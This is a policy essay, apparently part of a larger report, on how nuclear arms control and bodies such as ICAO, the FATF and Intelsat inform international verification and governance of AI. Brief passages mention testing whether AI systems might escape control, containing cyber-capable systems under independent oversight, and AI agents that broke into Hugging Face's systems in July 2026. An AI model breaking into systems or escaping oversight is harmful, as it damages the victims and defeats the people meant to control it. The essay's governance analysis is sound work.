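Mauricio Baker answers the technical objections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He studied how states verified three types of nuclear agreement, how well verification worked and the politics around it, then considered how to verify treaties on AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear verification has already handled.

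To prepare, engineers need to develop affordable ways for an inspector with access to a data centre to check what the hardware has done without exposing the owner's secrets or weakening security. Governments also need to set up an early, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents, so that they can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The IAEA's safeguards grew in much the same way, at first covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

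Baker's comparison is useful because it does not require AI verification to be perfect. Nuclear verification has remained in use despite missing things. Under the treaties that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few would not have changed the balance between them. States can tolerate some uncertainty in those conditions. Missing a violation might matter more with AI if one undeclared training run produced a system far ahead of everyone else's. If powerful systems instead arrive gradually and rivals catch up within months, one missed run would matter much less, and the nuclear standard of verification would probably be good enough.

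The reply also covers only the development of AI on large numbers of chips, under an agreement that states have already decided to make. It does not help with a model that someone has already copied or published, or with smaller systems that need few chips. Baker claims that verification need not prevent an agreement, which does not settle whether states want one.

### What happens after inspectors find a breach

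Even a correct finding by inspectors does not make a state comply. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines this problem using the IAEA's dealings with Iran and the OPCW's with Syria and Russia.

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the agency reported the case to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to negotiations and a 2015 agreement, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the agreement at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as the American sanctions tightened.

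In 2024 the agreement was still partly in effect, and Wasil took it as evidence that such deals can survive in a grey area. But European governments brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's annual conference that it had been forced to withdraw its inspectors, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, the inspectors had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months.

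The IAEA estimated in June 2025 that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency knew how to measure the stock, but its methods are of little use when inspectors cannot reach the material.

Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons and then broke it. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, but harsher action had to go through the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally. Wasil writes that the OPCW opened no formal investigation when the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had already lost its seat on the organisation's executive council and faced American sanctions.

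He concludes that enforcement depends on the great powers and that nobody should expect steady compliance. An AI agency that reported to the Security Council would face this problem because the United States and China, home to almost all the leading developers, both have a veto there. Neither is likely to vote for sanctions on itself. A trusted report from the agency could still make it harder for a government to deny a breach and give other states a reason to act together.

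Inspectors also benefit from insiders. The first public evidence of Iran's undeclared nuclear work came from political opponents, and defectors revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI agency would probably need protected ways for company employees to report undeclared work, since many people who work on a training run know its purpose.

Wasil still favours an inspectorate, but for a more limited purpose than the IAEA's. He thinks an agreement on advanced AI need not be permanent, and could give researchers some decades to learn to control such systems before it weakens. By that standard, the Iranian agreement's few years of verified compliance would count as a partial success, but a thirty-year project would need a much more stable agreement than Iran's.

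### Who would let the inspectors in?

US President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, seven years after the United States had offered the UN a far more ambitious plan for international control of atomic energy. In 2026 the main proposal for an AI counterpart came from two small countries, and the United States opposed it.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories want companies to test systems before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also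 want UN members to consider founding a body that would write common standards, enable verification and call governments together once AI passes certain levels of capability. Støre compared this body to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

The call's wording falls well short of the IAEA's powers. A body that "enables" verification might send inspectors into data centres or only publish methods for national authorities to use. The signatories have not defined the capability levels, and the call is not binding. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports, from an interview with Politico, that Stubb would personally like an IAEA-like agency within the UN, but wants to keep other forms open so that governments hostile to the UN do not reject the idea for that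 reason alone. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the initial signatories. Support later grew to more than 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, but the initiative most needed the countries where most frontier development takes place.

Two days after the call, the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing whether systems might escape control. He also wanted better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman's remarks were less specific than his 2023 statement. The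 Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he told the council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that international action would "require cooperation".

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he defended open-source models because he thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI and others would not. Open-source development conflicts with any arrangement like the NPT, since an agency cannot both restrict who may have the most capable systems and welcome their publication. The agency could let developers publish systems below a threshold, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, but the disagreement would then be about where to set it.

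According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, told the council that governments should not accept companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from the companies' own choices. This matters for inspection because an inspectorate would solve the problem of companies that want to slow down but cannot trust one another, by letting each see that the others had slowed too. It would only hinder companies that mostly want to win.

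Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. At the council meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's ambassador called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and Britain and France also favoured international action.

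China's general support for the UN does not amount to an offer of inspections. Still, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state research institutes, treats the IAEA's combination of inspections and technical help as a useful precedent. This is partly because the combination gives developing countries something in return for their compliance.

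People who have worked in or near weapons control disagree about the idea. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that Grossi opposed global control of AI in a July interview, but Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), covering the same interview, describes him only as sceptical. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, is more hopeful. He and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear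 weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

Some critics thought the Security Council had wasted its meeting. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD complains that the council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal. The article also cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s by concentrating on what the new body had to do. This is a fair answer to people who think any new agency must take as long to create as the IAEA did. But the states that founded the energy agency were oil importers with a common interest, and most were already allies.

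In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body with a smaller task, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which they think should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep such systems disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. An inspector could check this by examining the network connections of the building where the company tests the system, without knowing how much compute went into it.

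The registry is more like the IAEA's emergency centre, through which governments share information about nuclear accidents, than its safeguards. The United States and China have discussed a similar system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A government can join such a system without opening its data centres to anyone, which is probably why the two countries were willing to discuss it while Washington rejected a global regulator.

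## Why did the first plan for international control of atomic energy fail, and would AI meet the same obstacles?

In 1946, in its first plan for international control of atomic energy, the United States offered to hand its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international authority that would control every dangerous part of the industry. This went much further than inspection, which leaves companies and governments owning the technology. The negotiations failed within the year, and the IAEA followed only in 1957, with much weaker powers. Advocates of strong international control of AI can cite the plan as proof that governments will consider the idea, while sceptics can point to its failure as proof that governments will not accept it.

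### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written for its lessons about AI, calls the report the most detailed American proposal of the time.

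The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. If governments could lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors would have to keep showing that each plant's output went to peaceful uses. If only an international body could do it, an enrichment plant anywhere else would itself be a breach. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would:

- own all the raw materials for atomic energy and run the mines and refineries;
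- own and run every plant with a military use;
- do research on both peaceful and military uses;
- license and inspect the civilian power plants that states could still run.

The authority would spread its own plants across many countries. If the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead of the others. A similar provision would matter for any single AI laboratory of the kind discussed earlier, since the host country could seize its computers.

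The report also assumed that the authority could supply power plants with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and they were right. Without denatured fuel, the line between safe and dangerous activity was much less clear than the plan required.

Enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, so the plan depended on Soviet cooperation.

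### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it. He introduced his version on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts.

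Baruch left most mining and refining to private industry, under the authority's inspection or licence. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack and which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Historians think Moscow did not expect Washington to accept it.

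### Who gives up what first

All the American plans proceeded in stages, and in all of them the United States gave up its bombs last.

| Plan | First step | When the United States gives up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush, Truman's science adviser, November 1945 | Countries share basic research | At the end, after UN inspections have begun |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Countries reveal information about their atomic facilities in stages | At the end, with no date for it to stop making them |
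| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of raw materials | At the end |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Countries destroy their bombs | Within three months |

Each government proposed an order of steps that would have left it ahead if the other walked away. If Baruch's process had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have known where the Soviet Union mined its uranium, which would have helped American bombers find targets, and it would still have had its own bombs and factories. If Gromyko's had collapsed after the three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no tested system for finding out whether the Soviet Union was making any. American forces had shrunk after the war and could not have defended Western Europe without atomic bombs.

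Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this American power to decide later a "hidden U.S. veto". *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

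Dividing the plan into smaller stages might have helped, but the two sides had few concessions of equal size to exchange. The United States had only about seven bombs at the start of 1946, so handing over even a few, or letting anyone count them, would have revealed how small its advantage was. It also could not take back technical knowledge once it had shared it.

Baruch concentrated on the veto instead. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this a mistake, because a great power that broke the treaty would face a threat of war whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the public that the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for his plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

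### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, each probably sufficient on its own. Besides the order of steps, they describe a conflict between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union. Stalin also had political objections to foreign missions on Soviet territory, and his advisers expected any international authority to be American in practice.

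By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. American support for international control was not much firmer. Many officials regarded the bomb as the "winning weapon" and thought their monopoly would last. Bush and a colleague had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but a later American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

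Secrecy made these misjudgements worse. In January 1946 American military planners assumed that they had 196 bombs. Hardly anyone had thought seriously about international control before Hiroshima, because so few people knew that the bomb existed. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, while their relations worsened over Poland, Germany and Iran.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better preparation would probably not have saved the plan. In their view, success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's early death, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who worried far more about the distant future.

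Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, put more weight on fairness in their 2025 report on nuclear history and AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. From this they infer that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

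That advice is sensible, but the 1946 plan's failure is weak evidence for it. If Stalin would have refused any form of control, as Zaidi and Dafoe believe, a fairer plan would have failed too.

### Why the non-proliferation treaty succeeded

The two superpowers did reach an agreement two decades later. In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect led Washington and Moscow to cooperate tacitly. They began negotiating in earnest in 1965 and agreed on the NPT in 1968.

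Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. The terms also avoided the 1946 dispute because the immediate obligations fell on countries without the bomb, so neither superpower had to disclose its stocks or disarm before the other.

The treaty was only partly successful. Four of the eight states on McNamara's list (China, India, Israel and South Africa) went on to build nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, writes that nuclear cooperation among the great powers has broken down in recent years, even though such cooperation is still in their interest.

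Arms control agreements can succeed on unequal terms. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has accepted the NPT, which openly favours five states. Such terms can work when the weaker parties have little prospect of catching up or get something in return. They are much less likely to work on a rival that can build the technology itself, as the Soviet Union could in 1946 and China can with AI.

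Boudreaux and colleagues expect no broad AI treaty or other agreement until the major powers share a view of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in restraint. Specialists have not settled what it means either. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence.

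Stability may also be harder to reach with AI. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so at some point both sides have enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent in AI. Horowitz and Kahn add in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI is a matter of degree. Neither the United States nor China can expect to reach a level at which it no longer matters who is ahead.

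Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that the two countries could still be vulnerable to each other, because either could sabotage its rival's data centres if the rival seemed close to a decisive lead. This would give both a reason to hold back, as nuclear deterrence does, but only if each could see the other's progress and judge correctly when to act. In the late 1940s several American generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet atomic programme before it produced a bomb. The United States did not, partly because it had few bombs and did not know where the targets were, so a government with better intelligence might be more willing to strike.

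### The same obstacles in an AI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would delay the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. It plans to phase in the full agreement, so countries would again face the question of who moves first.

An agreement on AI could put the United States and China in the positions that the United States and the Soviet Union held in 1946, with chips in place of uranium and bombs. Suppose the first stage were a count of advanced AI chips. The United States already knows roughly how many its companies sell, but China would have to reveal how many restricted chips it had obtained and how many it could make, which is what American export officials most want to know. If the United States instead lifted its export controls first, China could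 buy the chips and then leave the agreement.

The United States and China both already build advanced AI, whereas only the United States had the bomb in 1946. They could exchange similar concessions, such as declaring one large data centre each. Zaidi and Dafoe list military equality among the circumstances that might have saved international control, and the United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons then. Hardware checks that don't reveal what a chip is computing would also ease the conflict between transparency and security, if engineers can make them work.

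Governments are as likely to be overconfident now as they were then. A government that expects to stay years ahead has little reason to bargain, and DeepSeek's progress in early 2025 suggests that such forecasts can be wrong again.

Ownership is a new difficulty. The American government owned the atomic plants it offered to transfer, but private companies own the most advanced AI systems and earn money from them. To make a similar offer, a president would first have to seize or buy the systems, and would face opposition from investors and customers that Truman never had to consider.

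Zaidi and Dafoe find it encouraging that a government with an atomic monopoly seriously discussed giving it up, which would have seemed naive a year earlier. Some researchers have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for AI, and Guerreschi leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which hopes to persuade Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. The name is an odd choice for a campaign that needs China's agreement, because the Soviet Union saw the original Baruch Plan as a trap.

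### How much one case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the plan's failure is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way instead of treating the result as the main evidence. Their sources are also uneven, because historians have written far more about American policy than about Soviet policy.

This caution is hard to reconcile with their confidence that the plan would have failed anyway. If several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, removing one would not have changed the result, so the failure reveals little about any one of them. The two governments' surviving arguments show that the order of steps divided them, but not that a better order would have produced an agreement.

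The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* appeared in the early 1970s, after the superpowers had signed their first limits on long-range missiles. The congressmen behind it hoped the old failure would offer lessons for the next round of talks. By then the two sides had comparable arsenals and were negotiating limits rather than the transfer of weapons to an international owner. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that nuclear-style institutions might suit AI if it proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that others can monitor. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide. The better comparison may therefore change as AI develops.

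### Hiroshima and the argument from a shared shock

Like Afina and Lewis, several researchers argue that nuclear control had an advantage that AI lacks, because everyone saw the danger of nuclear weapons at Hiroshima, whereas people still disagree about the danger of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also note this difference, and add that the risks of AI accidents can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic.

The shock of the atomic bomb made radical ideas respectable. Newspapers and scientists described future wars that would destroy whole cities, and the Second World War had already persuaded many people that ordinary diplomacy had failed. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report would probably not have been written without this mood.

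But the same shock also showed how powerful the weapon was. Stalin sped up his atomic programme after Hiroshima, and many American officials became less willing to give up the bomb. The bombing came 16 months before the plan failed and 23 years before the NPT. The shock was not enough to produce strong international control. A shared shock may still be necessary for it, though one case cannot prove that.

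The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be the closest AI has come to such an event. The UN panel's brief on the attack and the calls for common standards in September and October show that scientists and some governments took the wider danger seriously.

The American government did not treat the incident as a reason for international control, and Trump rejected such control at the UN two months later. The damage also looked nothing like a destroyed city, and the public had to rely on technical reports to understand it. An attack of this kind shows that the weapon is useful as well as dangerous, so a military planner could conclude that falling behind is the greater risk, as Moscow did after Hiroshima.

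### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping did reach a smaller agreement at the White House in September, to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

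On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next Trump–Xi meeting planned for Shenzhen later that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Bessent also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

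Because none of this opens a country's data centres to outsiders, the dispute over who goes first hardly arises. The incident channel resembles the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That line helped them manage emergencies while they kept building weapons. A warning system for AI could help in the same way, provided each government learns of incidents at its own companies in time to report them.

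Agreeing to talk proves little. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the UN commission that would study atomic control, and a year later his delegate abstained from the vote on the only plan the commission had approved. The exchange of testing methods will be a better measure of progress, because it requires each side to share something valuable. In a study of American help with other countries' nuclear safety, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. A list of topics for safety tests would reveal almost nothing, but showing how a laboratory measures a model's skill at cyberattacks could reveal how skilled its own models are. Officials on both sides will probably hesitate to share such methods.

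## Do aviation, shipping, finance and satellite bodies fit AI better?

An inspectorate like the IAEA needs governments to admit foreign inspectors to their most sensitive sites. Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering use a less intrusive system, in which an international body writes minimum standards and checks whether each government enforces them on its own companies. Other governments decide how to treat governments that don't. In satellite communications, the United States and its allies went further and owned the system together. Supporters of these models think they suit AI, a mostly commercial technology, better than a system designed for bomb material.

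### How a bad audit becomes expensive

Fifty-two governments took about a month at the end of 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Its standards cover areas such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and airport operations. Its auditors examine each country's aviation authority and leave the airlines to that authority. They check whether the country has the right laws, licenses its operators properly and corrects faults. ICAO publishes the results, but it cannot fine a government or ground a plane.

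Other governments can enforce ICAO standards because each controls its own airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign aviation authorities against these standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its authority falls short. The European Union has a similar policy. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

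In 2015, ICAO's auditors reported serious faults in the way Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO put a red flag against the country in June, and in December the FAA lowered its rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. The Thai government set up a new aviation authority and checked its airlines again. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the old rating until 2025.

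The restrictions applied to every Thai airline, however careful. This seems unfair, but it gave them all a reason to press the government for better oversight.

Governments also help each other pass ICAO audits. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*).

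The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits governments on shipping. Ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from a country that neglects IMO standards. Even ships from a compliant country can face extra inspections and delays after calling at a neglectful country's ports. But shipping has a loophole, since an owner can register a ship in almost any country that will take it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers, although few of the shipowners live there. Ports limit the damage by inspecting foreign ships whatever flag they fly.

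The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty. The G7 countries started it in 1989 to coordinate their rules against money laundering, and about 200 jurisdictions now commit to its recommendations. Officials from one country evaluate another's laws and check whether they work in practice. Since 2010 the FATF has published a "black" list and a "grey" list of countries with weak controls, which it updates three times a year.

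Private companies do most of the punishing. Banks abroad usually charge customers from a listed country more and take longer over their payments, according to the political scientist Julia Morse in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international bodies. Banks in the listed country then want their government to get the country off the list. Morse considers this pressure extremely effective.

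Flying has become safer and more countries comply with the FATF's recommendations, but it is hard to tell how much ICAO and the FATF have achieved. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But better engines, radar and training would have made flying safer without ICAO, and Trager and colleagues credit national regulators, airlines and airports with much of the improvement. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but concede that nobody can easily tell how much money laundering the FATF prevents.

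Their best evidence for tying standards to trade comes from a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. The study found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

### Certifying countries for civilian AI

Trager and colleagues want to apply the same design to AI. Their group of twelve includes two Microsoft employees and several people who have written other work on international AI bodies. The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except what governments build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Private companies do most frontier development, and the group expects agreement on military AI to take longer.

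An International AI Organization (IAIO) would operate as follows:

1. It would write minimum standards for the way governments regulate AI companies.
2. It would examine whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them, and certify the country if so.
3. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

The standards might require a government to license any training run above 10^24 operations, the companies that carry out such runs, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would account for the chips they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. The training threshold is low enough that about 350 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations.

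A certified country would refuse imports of AI products, and of goods whose supply chains "embody" AI, from uncertified countries. This could cover an online chatbot, a car with driving software trained by a company in an uncertified country, and perhaps a product designed with such a company's system. Certified countries could also refuse to export specialised chips, trained models and AI products to uncertified ones. Certification alone would not entitle a country to chips, because exporting governments would keep their other restrictions.

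Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade laws a condition of certification. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the laws only by acting together. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement might shrink to a voluntary version or collapse.

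National regulators would inspect their own companies, so the United States would not have to let foreign inspectors see how American companies train their models. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Outside monitoring may also be more convincing than a country's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to those of a lift company, since a sign saying that the owner had checked the lift would be less convincing.

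The IAIO would still need some secret information to write good standards. Telling it about a cheaper training method, so that it could adjust the threshold, might reveal the method to competitors. After the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, it adopted methods for handling intelligence, such as private briefings for the director general and access for only a few staff. Trager and colleagues would borrow these methods, which they expect to ease the problem but not solve it.

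Trager and colleagues also think the trade restrictions would probably be lawful. World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict trade to protect life or essential security, but a disputed restriction may have to pass a necessity test. Judges would ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues believe controls based on agreed standards would pass if they reduced the risks effectively. An import ban that is easy to evade would do badly on that test.

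### Does AI have a landing right?

A plane is registered in one country and must land at one of a limited number of airports, and an airline that loses permission to land loses money immediately. The IAIO needs a comparable point at which a certified country can refuse access, and there are several candidates.

| What a country could refuse | Who would carry out the refusal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
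| Advanced chips | Chipmakers and customs officers | Strong against countries that cannot make their own |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies | Fairly strong if they check their customers |
| An online AI service | App stores, payment companies, internet providers and the developer's local office | Strong against a company that wants the business, weaker against determined users |
| Goods made with the help of AI | Importers and customs officers | Weak unless reliable records follow the goods |
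| A model that anyone can download | Nobody in particular | Very weak |

Chips come closest to having a port of entry, which is why Belfield's proposed agreement on secure chips also relies on them.

The rule on goods that embody AI would be the hardest to enforce. If a programmer at a washing machine factory in a certified country wrote part of the control software with a chatbot from an uncertified country, the machines would look and run like any others. Forestry has a similar difficulty with legal and illegal timber, and the Forest Stewardship Council deals with it by certifying each business that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues note that people can also mark digital files to show their origin, but a programmer can copy a few lines of code into a new file without the mark. The rule would be more practical if it covered only products that contain an AI model, because a carmaker,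 for example, knows which driving software it installs.

The FATF may be a better model for regulating online services than ICAO. Like online services, money can cross borders as data, without passing a customs officer. Governments can control much of it because it moves through banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and obey regulators who could take away their licences. Cloud companies could play the same role for computing power. Microsoft suggests that governments license them and require them to identify their customers and ask for proof that a customer has told its home government about a large training run. As one of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft would face these duties itself, although it could afford the compliance staff more easily than a small competitor.

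People can avoid banks by using cash, and they can similarly use AI without going through a company by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

Barring foreign AI products also protects a country much less than barring unsafe airlines. When Japan keeps out an unsafe airline, its airports and the people under the flight path are immediately safer. But a dangerous AI system can do harm in a country that never bought it. Hugging Face had not imported the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, and a ban on AI products from their country of origin would not have stopped them. For the most serious risks, trade restrictions can work only by persuading the other government to regulate.

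How well trade restrictions enforce standards depends on which side needs the trade more. Thailand wanted access to Japan and the United States much more than either needed Thai airlines. Most countries buy the leading AI systems from American companies, so if the United States stayed out of a certification scheme, a group of middle-sized countries that refused uncertified AI would mainly deprive its own businesses.

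Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They would also let a smaller group of countries start and add members later. If that group included the United States, certification could put real pressure on most of the world. But the United States rejected a global regulator in September 2026, and without US membership the group would have little to withhold from uncertified countries.

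Certification could still prevent a loophole like the one in shipping. If strict regulation in a few countries drove developers to lenient ones, a common certification requirement for buying chips or selling in large markets would remove much of the advantage of moving.

### Intelsat, a shared project under American leadership

The other commercial model is a project that governments own together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might work. They think writers too often use CERN or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model for a technology whose main uses will probably be commercial. They propose considering Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global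 network of communications satellites.

The United States could have built that network alone. The telephone company AT&T wanted to run its own system, which would mostly have served rich countries, but Washington hoped to win over developing countries and score a victory over the Soviet Union in space. In 1962 Congress passed a law creating COMSAT, a private company that would work with other nations on a global system. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the satellites, and other companies competed for the contracts to develop them. Members contributed capital and paid for the service, and in return they received a share of the profits and access to the technology.

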